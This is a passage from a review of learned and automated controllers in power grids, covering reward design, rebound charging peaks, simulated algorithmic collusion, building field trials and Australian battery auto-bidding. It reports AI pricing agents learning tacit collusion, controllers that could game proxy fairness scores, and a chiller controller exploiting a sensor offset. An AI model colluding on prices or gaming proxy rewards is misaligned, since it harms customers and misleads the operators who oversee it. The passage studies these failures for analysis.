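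Other cases may go unnoticed because nobody measures the harm. The microgrid study by Deng and colleagues leaves battery wear out of its operating cost, and the trading studies by Ren and Wilk do not model the network's limits. A controller in those simulations could wear out a battery or overload a line without the results showing it, so the lack of reports from such studies is weak evidence of how common the problem is. To estimate that reliably, researchers would need to publish the rewards they discarded and separate measurements of the behaviour each one produced.

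## Simulations of many self-interested controllers

The errors described so far are in a single controller's reward. When several controllers share a grid, they can together overload equipment or raise prices even if each maximises its own reward correctly, because no controller's reward reflects the full harm it causes the others.

### Splitting the overload penalty

Suppose again that each of the five homes has its own controller and pays an equal share of the 30p overload penalty, or 6p per kilowatt-hour. On an ordinary day, an extra kilowatt-hour of charging earns a home the 20p spread and costs it at most 6p. The table shows what one home earns over the cheap hour.

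| | This home charges at 2 kW | This home charges at 5 kW |
|---|---|---|
| The other four charge at 2 kW | 40p | 82p |
| The other four charge at 5 kW | −32p | 10p |

Full charging earns the home 42p more in either case, so all five homes charge fully. The transformer runs at 35 kW and each home nets 10p, when each would have netted 40p if all had stayed within the limit. A home that holds back alone makes a net loss of 32p but saves each neighbour 18p. Better training does not help, because a controller that learns more accurately will charge fully more reliably.

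On an ordinary day, the 30p penalty outweighed the 20p spread when one controller bore all of it. If five homes split the penalty equally, it would have to exceed £1 for each home's share to outweigh the spread, and with fifty homes it would have to exceed £10.

### New peaks from a shared price

Most households pay nothing for overloading the local transformer, so a device that minimises the bill responds only to the price of electricity. If that price is the same everywhere, devices on the same street tend to charge together. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 18 simulations of home batteries, and a new peak appeared in almost all of them. The table gives five of the results.

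| Simulated fleet | Measure | Before | With price response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 German houses, 80% with solar panels and a battery | Combined peak | 105 kW | 263 kW |
| Groups of ten homes in Austin, Texas | Peak at the grid connection | 50 kW | 64 kW |
| 2,440 customers in southern Jordan | Midday peak | 9 MW | 16 MW |
| Groups of 100 British households | Combined peak | | 2% higher |
| 940 German households with batteries, electric cars and heat pumps | Transformer overloads per year | 0 | about 4,800 |

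Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, gives a short formula for these peaks. If the price is fixed in advance, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour, and

new peak = other load in the cheapest hour + (number of batteries × power of each)

For the five homes, this gives the same 35 kW as before. The size of the spread doesn't matter as long as it is large enough to make charging worthwhile. Battery capacity affects only how long the peak lasts.

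### When the price responds to the fleet

A fixed price is realistic for one street but not for a whole country. If millions of batteries charge in the cheapest hour, their demand raises the price in that hour, and some would do better by charging at another time. In equilibrium, the price is the same in every hour in which the fleet charges below full power, so charging spreads across the night.

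Hirth simulated a German neighbourhood of 100 households, half of which owned a home battery. With fixed prices, the neighbourhood's peak import rose by 83%. It fell by 6% when prices responded to a national fleet of such batteries. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 electric cars that charge at 11 kW. The peak rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with responsive ones.

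Both figures for cars are adjusted for the neighbourhood's 18% higher electricity consumption. Without that adjustment, the fixed-price peak is about 600 kW, up from 143 kW, and the responsive-price peak is about a quarter above its original level. Even the smaller increase could matter for a transformer with little spare capacity.

The formula for responsive prices treats the night as a valley in national demand, net of wind and solar output, which the fleet fills to a level surface. If the valley is V-shaped,

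local charging peak = s × √(r × E)

where E is the energy that all flexible devices in the market store that night, s is the neighbourhood's share of it, and r is the steepness of the valley's sides. In Hirth's base case, 50 local batteries of 8 kWh and 4 kW belong to a national total of 136 GWh. If the valley's sides rise by 3 GW per hour (an assumed figure), they charge at no more than about 59 kW together. With a fixed price they would reach 200 kW.

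This protection is weaker where devices are concentrated. When only a quarter of German neighbourhoods had the cars, the peak in those neighbourhoods rose by about three quarters, even with responsive prices. The national price depends on demand from the whole national fleet, so the many cars in a wealthy suburb can overload the local transformer without changing the price much.

The result also depends on the simulations' assumption that households spread themselves across the night as the market expected, even though a battery earns the same in any of those hours once the price is flat. Hirth points out that if one hour becomes slightly cheaper, identical batteries all move to it. If retailers anticipate that move, the hour becomes expensive and the batteries move again. Identical copies of one learned policy, given the same readings, would be prone to this. An aggregator that controls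 its fleet directly can avoid it by assigning the hours itself.

Hirth's simulations use optimisers with perfect knowledge of future prices, not learned controllers, to control the batteries and cars. Learned controllers that followed prices equally well would cause the same peaks, while less accurate ones might cause smaller peaks because their mistakes would vary from home to home.

### Remedies for simultaneous charging

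One remedy is to give every controller the whole group's reward. For the five homes, an extra kilowatt-hour above the transformer's rating then changes every controller's reward by 20 − 30 = −10p, so none gains by causing an overload. The shared reward still does not depend on how the savings are divided, and it still contains any error in the penalty. On a 50p day, all five controllers would still overload the transformer.

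Simulations provide little direct evidence on how much shared rewards help. Salazar-Peña and colleagues included shared terms in each agent's reward, but their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of those terms.

The evidence for local prices is stronger. Hirth's review of car charging describes a simulation by Flath and Gottwalt of 900 households with electric cars and wind power. With a price posted in advance, the peak reserve requirement was more than ten times as high as under a flat tariff. When the price followed the neighbourhood's net load, including the cars' response, the peak was well below that under the flat tariff. This works because the price rises with the same load that can overload the equipment.

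A network charge that varies by time of day but is fixed in advance does not have this property. In Hirth's formula, it acts like any other fixed price and can move the peak into the cheap period. Other designs may do better. In a simulation of ten German networks in Hirth's review, dynamic prices raised the cost of grid reinforcement from €22 million to €55 million under a flat network charge per kilowatt-hour, but by less than €1 million under a different charge design.

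In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets*, Levy, Segev and colleagues (2026) tested a payment that rises with the square of each customer's purchases. The system operator, a learning agent, set prices and scheduled generation, while storage owners traded for profit. The quadratic payment substantially reduced the use of reserve power stations compared with a linear one, but storage activity increased total demand. When the operator learned to schedule generation with no storage in the market, it used more reserve than a simple rule that followed the forecast.

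Such a payment depends on how much one customer buys, regardless of the load on the transformer. If each of the five homes paid an extra 5p times the square of its charging in kilowatt-hours, each would stop at 2 kW, where one more unit would cost as much as it saves. The street would stay within its limit, but a home charging alone would also stop at 2 kW and leave most of the spare capacity unused.

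Staggering spreads the response over time. If the 20p spread lasted for three hours, two homes could charge in the first hour, two in the second and one in the third, and all the batteries would fill without an overload. With only one cheap hour, staggering would lose some of the saving.

In a Quebec case study of overnight car charging, described in the *Electric Vehicle Aggregation Review* (2023), a schedule based on forecasts and past charging reduced the ratio of peak to off-peak load by 21%. A mix of tariffs can have a similar effect. In a German simulation in Hirth's review, households chose between hourly prices and a three-level tariff. Hours of overload rose from 2 to 111 a year, but the highest load fell because the households did not all respond at once.

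### How sellers can learn to keep prices high

Controllers that sell electricity can harm customers without overloading the grid. One way is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) builds on a study by Calvano and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020). In the 2020 study, pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although they did not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

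Suppose two aggregators sell stored energy every evening at either a high or a low price. Each earns £100 if both choose high, and £50 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it wins most of the sales and earns £150, while the other earns £20. An aggregator that considers only one evening will choose low.

The calculation changes if each controller's state includes the previous evening's prices. Suppose that one aggregator would respond to a price cut by charging the low price from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth £1,000 to the other aggregator, while cutting it is worth £600 (£150 that evening plus £450 from later evenings). The price cut would be worth more if the discount factor were below 0.5. A learning controller can find this out by cutting its price, facing a lower price from its competitor on later evenings, and reducing its estimate of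 what a price cut is worth.

Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes this kind of response from costly punishment. The aggregator that responds with a low price acts in its own immediate interest, since it earns £50 instead of £20, and competitive firms do the same. A seller that gives up profit now to make its rival's price cut unprofitable provides much stronger evidence of collusion, although Dorner accepts that a response without this sacrifice can sometimes be enough to sustain high prices.

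High prices can also come from poor learning. Suppose a controller tried the low price only early in training, when its rival was also charging the low price, and earned £50. It later earns £100 at the high price and never tries the low price again, so it doesn't discover that cutting its price would now earn £150. Both controllers keep charging the high price, even though neither would punish the other for a price cut.

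Abada and Lambin (2023) make this argument about storage in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* They simulated competing batteries run by simple, independent learning algorithms. The batteries reached outcomes that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin suggest the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than a sophisticated strategy. The remedy depends on the cause, because more exploration would lower the price in the example above but might not end a strategy based on punishment.

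### Four generators on seven buses

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested for tacit collusion in a simulated wholesale market. The market has four generators, with a combined capacity of 157 MW, and seven buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In each round, the generators submit bids and the market operator chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand within the line limits. Each bus has its own price, which reflects the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity there.

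Each generator has a learned controller that chooses how steeply its bid rises above its true cost, up to a cap of €4,000 per megawatt-hour. The reward is the generator's profit. The controller receives its generator's output and profit, the price at every bus, and a record of earlier rounds, but not the other generators' bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the controllers for 100,000 rounds with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm.

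They created 18 market settings by combining three levels of demand (66, 85 and 96 MW), three levels of cost difference between generators, and a network with or without line limits. Bids raised prices only modestly above the competitive level when there were no line limits, but much more when there were, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

Line limits can raise prices without any collusion. If an area needs 12 MW and the line into it carries only 8 MW, a generator inside the area will sell the other 4 MW at almost any price. To separate this market power from collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected three settings and applied three tests:

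- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to make the bid that was most profitable in the short term, then checked whether its rivals temporarily lowered their bids and reduced its profit.
- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the controllers with a very low discount factor and little memory, which should make collusion harder to learn.
- **Repeated best responses.** Starting from the learned bids, they let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid. Under collusion, profits should rise at first and then fall below their learned level.

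| Setting, all with line limits | Response to the forced bid | With short-sighted controllers | Repeated best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Rivals lower their bids, then return | Response disappears | Profits rise, then mostly fall below the learned level |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals respond strongly | Response disappears | Profits rise, then fall below the learned level for all four |
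| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear response | Still no response | No such pattern |

The paper concludes that the results in the two low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion, and that market power created by the network better explains the high prices in the third. Short-sighted controllers did not consistently bid lower in any of the three settings, so much of the price increase would probably remain without collusion. The paper does not estimate how much collusion added.

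The punishment test provides the best evidence, because a failure to explore would not explain this response. But it does not show whether the rivals gave up profit when they lowered their bids, so Dorner's milder explanation remains possible. The other two tests are less decisive. A controller with almost no memory cannot react to a rival's earlier bid, so an ordinary competitive response would disappear as well. And a profitable bid that a generator has not tried could indicate either collusion or poor learning.

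The two-of-three result does not show how common collusion is, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou deliberately chose the most suspicious settings that were stable enough to test and did not apply the three tests to the other 15. They also held demand, costs and the network fixed throughout each setting, which makes it easier for controllers to settle on a pattern and notice when a rival departs from it. In a real market, a price could also fall because the wind picked up.

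As in the central training described earlier, the critics could use information from the whole market, although each controller bid alone afterwards. Competing firms would not normally have this information, so they might find coordination harder if they trained their controllers separately.

Dorner argued in 2021 that simulations of algorithmic collusion used markets too simple to show what would happen in real ones. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou answer part of this objection by including an electricity network and neural-network controllers, but their market is still simple, with four generators and fixed demand. Dorner was more concerned about competitors buying the same centralised pricing software, a practice that might already justify new laws. Aggregators could do the same by using one supplier's bidding software. A later section covers evidence from real markets, including the bids of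 Australian batteries.

### Grid performance as more operators use AI

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated grid could perform worse when more of its operators used AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, their working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a grid in which some operators generate power and others, called load aggregators, decide how much demand to serve. At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to change its decision, unless a communication failure has cut that operator off.

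The operators in this model do not learn. Each chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(T × u(a)), where u(a) is its payoff from that action. A higher T makes the best action more likely, but every available action has some chance of being chosen. Operators with AI can choose any action, while those without it can choose only actions close to their current one.

Tapia and colleagues tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled operators of each type, with 50 runs of 1,000 steps in each case. They measured social welfare, which combined the operators' benefits and costs with a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. The best possible value was close to zero. With few AI-enabled operators, welfare averaged about −15,000 at the end of the runs. As their number increased, welfare rose faster at first, but in more of the runs it then fell towards about −4.5 million and did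 not recover.

The cause was the wider choice of actions. Suppose that each bad action is 10,000 times less likely than the best one. An operator with 200 bad actions available then chooses one about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.04% for an operator with only four. A bad action from the full range can also be a much larger change, which operators limited to small changes cannot quickly offset.

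This differs from the failure in the five-home example because every operator's payoff includes the whole mismatch penalty. Their incentives are therefore largely aligned, and the damage comes from mistakes. In the model, operators without AI evaluate their options correctly but have fewer of them. RAND's article for general readers attributes the decline to these operators struggling to understand the others' unexpected moves, but the model includes no such confusion.

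Tapia and colleagues also modelled three other benefits of AI: faster decisions, fewer communication failures and a higher chance of choosing the best action. None caused a similar decline, so the result does not show that more AI makes the grid worse in general. The simulations changed one capability at a time, so an operator with both a wider choice and better judgement might not make the damaging mistakes. Limiting everyone to small changes also reduced welfare, which settled at about −970,000.

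It is uncertain how many AI-enabled operators there are when the decline begins, because the paper gives inconsistent numbers for the run that quickly reached the best value and stayed there. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they based theirs on, and their model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. They describe the work as exploratory.

### Fairness scores in the reward

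RAND's article also warns that an AI system might divert electricity from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's overall performance. One response is to include fairness in the reward. Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for households that sell solar power to their neighbours. After each hour of trading, a large language model receives the record of trades and returns three scores between 0 and 1:

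- **Grid reliance** is 1 if local trades meet all demand.
- **Fairness between sellers** is 1 if all sellers sell the same amount.
- **Fair pricing** is 1 if prices are close to their median.

A seller's reward is its profit plus a weighted bonus for each score. The weights increase gradually during training so that the bonuses do not overwhelm the profit signal early on. Jadhav and colleagues report more local trading, strong fairness scores and lower costs for consumers than buying everything from the grid. The cost baseline is easy to beat, since any local trade below the grid price lowers the buyer's bill.

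The scores are themselves proxies, and controllers may learn to raise them without making the market fairer. None of the three scores measures how high prices are. If local sellers met all demand, sold equal amounts and charged just below the grid price, they would receive the maximum scores. Tacit collusion could produce this outcome, and the pricing score would reward sellers for charging similar prices.

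The bonus for fairness between sellers has another problem, because its formula multiplies a fairness score by the seller's own share of total sales. Suppose there are five sellers, and the score falls in a straight line from 1 when they sell equal amounts to 0 when one makes every sale. With equal sales, each seller receives 20% of the maximum bonus. If one seller takes half the market and the others split the rest equally, the score falls to 0.625, but that seller's bonus rises to 0.625 × 50%, or about 31%. A term meant to encourage equal sharing can therefore reward a seller for taking more than an equal share. This follows from the formula and the assumed score; Jadhav and colleagues do not report such behaviour.

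Using a language model adds another source of error, because its score may differ from what the trades justify. For these three measures, a designer could calculate the scores directly from the trading record, which would make them repeatable and easier to check. A language model might be more useful for aspects of fairness that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a household could afford to heat its home, but errors in the score would also be hardest to detect in those cases.

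## Field trials of learned controllers

Most trials of learned policies on real equipment took place in buildings, where the controller adjusted temperatures, valves or cooling machinery. There is much less evidence on batteries, electric cars and the grid itself.

A policy controls equipment if its output reaches the device without a person approving each action. If an operator decides whether to follow it, the policy is only advisory. A report's wording can make this difference unclear. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their controller's outputs "recommendations", but the building's control system carried them out automatically once an operator switched the controller on.

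### Cooling in commercial buildings

Luo's team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. Their controller ran two chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of a building. One plant served several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

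Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Energy use under the learned controller was about 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the commercial complex.

This is a strong design because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. Savings were smaller in hot weather with high loads, when the equipment ran near full capacity and the controller had less choice. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the saving over a full summer could be lower. But the saving at an average plant could be higher, because engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trials.

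The controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for breaking these limits, the same difficulty as choosing w in the five-home reward. Instead, they trained neural networks to predict the readings, so that the controller could discard any action that seemed likely to break a limit and choose from the rest. The predictions were sometimes wrong, and readings went outside their limits about as often as under Trane's rules, partly because some limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

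The building management system checked each of the policy's actions and could change it. Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if the controller found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the controller off at any time, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

One learned behaviour depended on a faulty sensor. The water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe's sensor, so setting the chiller to 45°F gave a pipe reading of 43°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is too warm even though the recorded temperature is within the limit.

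Four years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Su and colleagues do count it, and Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. The boundary between reinforcement learning and predictive control is unclear here, because Luo's controller comes close to predictive control when it predicts energy use over the next 15 minutes and searches up to 100,000 possible actions.

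Su and colleagues list two other commercial cases. Pilots at small data centres belonging to TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, cut annual electricity use by nearly 12%. In a 15,000 m² building in northern Europe, spending on heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 54%. The review gives no comparison method or uncertainty for either figure, and the fall in spending could partly reflect cheaper energy. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists an office trial from February to April 2018 that cut heating by about 16.7%, and a summer 2023 trial in a laboratory building that saved 15% to 50% of energy.

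### A heat pump in an Indiana house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a learned controller on one heat pump in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, from 23 January to 23 February 2025. Each hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours with a learned model of the house and sent a target temperature to the thermostat. The researchers excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. This left 23 days, which they compared with 65 days of ordinary thermostat control and 23 days of model predictive control, all from the winter of 2022–23.

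The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Ordinary control | Predictive control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | | 18.1% (4.4–30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6–38.4%) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | | 11.3% (7.3–15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

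Much of the learned controller's energy savings came from keeping the house cooler. The occupants preferred 19.5°C on average. Practitioners usually accept a predicted dissatisfaction rate of up to 10%. The occupants reported discomfort three times, once on the second day and twice in mid-February. A fixed rule prevented the policy from setting a target below 17°C. Energy savings did not differ statistically significantly between learned and predictive control by either measure.

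Mulayim and colleagues say the controller kept the house too cool on a cold day because the reward gave comfort too little weight, but their published figures point to a different cause. The reward subtracts $3 for each hour that the house is one degree away from the preferred temperature, and 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour. On the cold day, the controller kept the house 1–2°C too cool and used 79.4 kWh, compared with 92.9 kWh under ordinary control on a similar day. That saved about $2 of electricity, but a full day at one degree too cool subtracts $72 from the reward. The reward also subtracts 80 cents per kilowatt of peak demand, which is far too little to make up the difference.

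The controller therefore did badly on its own reward, so this is not reward hacking. Incomplete learning is a more likely explanation. The controller plans with a simpler internal cost formula, which it normally adjusts once a day to improve the reward. The formula's weight on comfort was still rising when the trial ended. The thermostat also measured temperature in a different place from the controller's sensor and often stopped heating too early.

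Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing the learned controller in another house would take six days of an engineer's time, compared with nine for predictive control. Even one day could cost more than $1,000, which they equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home. The labour would have to become much cheaper before either method paid for itself.

### Other home trials

Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier home trials of learned heating or cooling, with 43 test days in total.

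| Site and year of publication | Equipment | Test days | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, Belgium, 2016 | Air conditioning in a test room with solar panels | 3 | Lower peak export of solar power |
| Knoxville, Tennessee, 2020 | Two-zone air conditioning in a detached house | 5 | 11–21% lower cost than a simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2022 | Underfloor heating in part of a demonstration building | 5 | 27% less energy than a measured baseline |
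| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2025 | Ceiling heating in part of a demonstration building | 30 | 26–32% less energy than a measured baseline |

In at least one larger trial, cited by Luo and colleagues, Kazmi and colleagues (2018) controlled hot-water tanks and heat pumps in 20 houses.

The high savings in Dübendorf may not carry over to whole buildings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes this problem in its title. One possible cause is that a cooler room draws heat from neighbouring rooms, whose heating then uses more energy.

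Learned controllers have not clearly outperformed good predictive control in the field. Mulayim and colleagues report that Wang and Dong measured energy savings of 48% for soft actor-critic and more than 50% for a predictive controller in a commercial test building.

The most recent home trial ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026 in an occupied house in Madrid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of an actor-critic controller trained entirely in simulation. Every half hour, the controller set the temperature of the water leaving one heat pump and opened or closed the underfloor heating valves for each zone. The trial had no period of conventional control for comparison, so it did not measure whether the controller saved energy.

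Manjavacas and colleagues report that the only comfort violations were less than 1°C above the upper limit. But the weather was mild and sunny, and some rooms kept warming with their heating valves fully closed. The water temperature stayed near 34°C, close to the constant 35°C in some of their earlier simulations, so a fixed setting might have worked about as well. The team plans longer tests in colder weather.

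### Batteries, car charging and power stations

None of the deployed cases in Su and colleagues' review involves a home or site battery, electric car charging, or voltage control by a grid operator. Their list is not exhaustive, since it omits the trial in 20 houses. The 2022 Dübendorf trial came closest to car charging, but it used an emulated car.

The review by Su and colleagues lists two systems at power stations. DeepThermal adjusted combustion at four large coal-fired plants in China. In experiments lasting 60 to 90 minutes at three levels of output, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% from its starting value. There was no parallel run under normal control, so it is hard to tell how much of these small changes came from the policy. The review does not specify whether the policy controlled the equipment or advised the plant's operators. The other system tunes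 four gas turbines in Dubai, and the review describes its potential to lower emissions of nitrogen oxides. Both systems tune individual generating units rather than allocate electricity among customers on a shared network.

### Differences between the simulator and the site

Real sites often lack the sensors to supply every reading that the simulator provides. In Madrid, two of the readings the controller had used in training were unavailable, so Manjavacas and colleagues had to retrain it without them. Real sunshine and outdoor humidity also differed from the simulator's weather file. Indoor humidity sometimes jumped when people showered and left the bathroom door open, which the model did not include. The team added these effects to the simulator before training the controller again.

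Commands can arrive late or not at all. The Madrid valves took one to two minutes to move, which hardly matters when the controller acts every half hour and the floor warms slowly. Lost Wi-Fi connections were more serious, because a valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision. On the five-home street, a lost command to stop charging could leave the transformer overloaded until the next decision. Su and colleagues say that some grid emergencies require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds.

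Lost commands are especially a problem for a controller that keeps learning. If a command to lower the target temperature never reaches the thermostat but the log records it as carried out, the house stays warm and the controller wrongly learns that lowering the target has no effect. Mulayim and colleagues' trial had five interruptions, totalling about seven days of downtime, and they recommend confirming each change with the thermostat before the controller learns from it. The solar heating parameter in their learned model also became negative, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. They suspect that limited variation in the data and mismatches between planned and actual heating contributed to such errors.

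Equipment and occupant behaviour change too. Chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and mineral deposits build up, then improve suddenly after cleaning. Sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. In Madrid, the floor responded so slowly that occupants sometimes adjusted the heating repeatedly. These adjustments worked against the policy and made its effects harder to measure.

The Madrid reward covered comfort and energy use but not compressor wear. Frequent starts wear out a heat pump, so Manjavacas and colleagues limited the controller to two actions an hour. In simulations, allowing up to 12 actions an hour had improved performance only slightly, so the limit probably did little harm to performance. They suggest adding a penalty for compressor starts to future rewards. This is the kind of omission discussed earlier, but here the designers noticed it and limited the wear without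 having to choose a penalty weight.

### Stages of deployment

Developers usually start by training offline, either in a simulator or on records from the existing controller. Mulayim and colleagues trained their controller to imitate a month of ordinary heating before it began learning in the house. Offline training avoids experiments on occupants, but historical records may contain too little variety. Trane's rules had made many of the same choices throughout the records, so Luo and colleagues' neural network could predict energy use well without learning the effects of its own actions. They discovered this by checking the network against known relationships, such as the extra energy used when too many chillers run at low load. The network learned some effects only after they discarded the old records and trained it on data from its own operation.

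Next, a controller can run in parallel without affecting the equipment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for digital models of buildings, in which the model at first only monitors the plant while the existing system stays in charge, and later suggests settings that the existing system applies. Running in parallel can expose missing readings and absurd commands, but it cannot show where the policy's own actions would lead. Small errors that add up, such as the slight hourly over-discharge described earlier, go unnoticed because the real battery never follows the commands.

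Developers then restrict what the policy can do. In the Indiana house, the controller could set only the target temperature, while the manufacturer's system ran the compressor and fans. Luo and colleagues' controller explored 5% of the time, but only with actions that it predicted would stay within the limits. A later section explains such safety filters.

Finally, a conventional controller must be ready to take over. Returning to the old rules works well for a chiller plant because a few minutes of poor settings usually do little lasting harm. It helps less if a policy has emptied a battery just before the evening peak. The fallback rule can also cause problems. If a communication failure hits all five homes in the cheap hour and each battery falls back to charging at full power, the batteries overload the transformer even though the learned policy made no mistake.

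Su and colleagues recommend deploying reinforcement learning first in microgrids, buildings and demand response programmes, then in regional tasks such as voltage regulation, and last in critical tasks such as frequency stability. They consider it unsuitable at present for relay protection, which must isolate electrical faults within milliseconds, and for the most safety-critical dispatch decisions.

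### Rare conditions and shared networks

The trials provide good evidence that learned controllers can run real cooling and heating equipment for weeks or months, and some evidence that they save energy. They provide much less evidence about rare failures. A condition that occurs on one day in a hundred, like the 50p days discussed earlier, had an 88% chance of not occurring during the 13-day Madrid trial, and a 64% chance of not occurring during the roughly 45 days of learned control in each of Luo's trials. Even if a controller had no failures in 23 days, its true failure rate could be as high as 12% of similar days, at the 95% confidence level.

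Testing in a single building also cannot reveal harm that requires several controllers, such as the overload on the five-home street. Adding more homes would help reveal such harm, but would not help much with rare conditions. A trial needs about 3,000 days to have a 95% chance of encountering a condition that occurs on one day in a thousand. A hundred homes provide 3,000 home-days in a month, but they all experience the same 30 days of wholesale prices and much the same weather. Researchers could instead send an artificial 50p spread to five real homes while a separate device keeps the transformer within its rating.

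## Observation of commercial batteries and automated devices

Large commercial batteries compete in the same market every day, including on days with extreme prices, so their records can reveal problems that a short trial in one building would miss. In Australia, the market operator publishes every battery's bids, but the software behind them is private, so outsiders must infer what it maximises from the battery's behaviour.

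### The size of the fleets and the software that runs them

Australia's National Electricity Market covers the eastern states and South Australia. It had about 0.3 GW of large batteries in 2020 and 7.8 GW in early 2026, according to pv magazine Australia's *No country for old peakers* (2026). The total reached 9 GW by the June quarter of 2026, according to the market operator's figures in Renew Economy's *Wholesale power prices plunge as renewables surge, batteries boom*. Household battery capacity also grew by 41%.

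Grid-scale batteries are much larger than the distributed energy resources discussed so far, and they bid directly in the wholesale market instead of through an aggregator. But their owners often rely on another company's software to construct the bids, much as households rely on aggregators to run their batteries. Aggregators' instructions to individual homes are not normally public, so the behaviour of commercial software is easier to observe in large batteries.

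The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) describes auto-bidding as the use of an algorithm with preset instructions to decide at least part of a bid, with little or no human intervention. Auto-bidding software makes the vast majority of rebids (changes to submitted bids) from batteries and renewable generators. The bulletin's description covers simple rules and mathematical optimisation, so a battery that bids automatically may not use a learned policy.

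The two largest commercial suppliers, Fluence and Tesla, described their bidding systems to a government consultation in January 2026, with Fluence giving more detail about its method. Fluence (2026) says its Mosaic system forecasts prices with machine learning, then optimises bids within market rules, physical limits and the owner's settings. It contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which it considers impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably enforce limits such as warranty conditions. By this account, Mosaic does not use reinforcement learning to choose bids. Tesla (2026) says its Autobidder system optimises bids using forecasts and owners' settings but does not name the method, so Autobidder may or may not use reinforcement learning.

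### Why a battery might hold energy back

The Australian market runs an auction in each region every five minutes. A battery can divide the power it offers among ten price bands. Its owner fixes the price of each band the day before, but can move power between bands until shortly before the auction. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until they meet demand, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone in the region.

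Suppose a battery offers 40 MW at $80 per megawatt-hour and another 60 MW at $300, and the auction price is $100. (Amounts in this part of the section are in Australian dollars.) The battery sells 40 MW and holds back 60 MW. This may be sensible if the stored energy will be worth more in an hour. The owner may also hold back because selling more would lower the price it receives for the first 40 MW. Both reasons concern only the owner's own profit. A lower price would also reduce other batteries' earnings, so software that took those earnings into account would hold back more often.

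Eschenbaum (2026), an economist at Swiss Economics, tried to separate these motives in the working paper *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*. It covers 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026, with more than four million observations at five-minute intervals. He identified the bidding software from investor filings, owners' public statements, and known combinations of hardware and software, and could link 42 of the batteries to 11 suppliers. Tesla's software ran 14 of them (2.32 GW) and Fluence's ran 10 (2.19 GW), together about two-thirds of the linked capacity. The data do not show when an owner changed supplier, so some links may be wrong for part of the period.

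### Bids that move together

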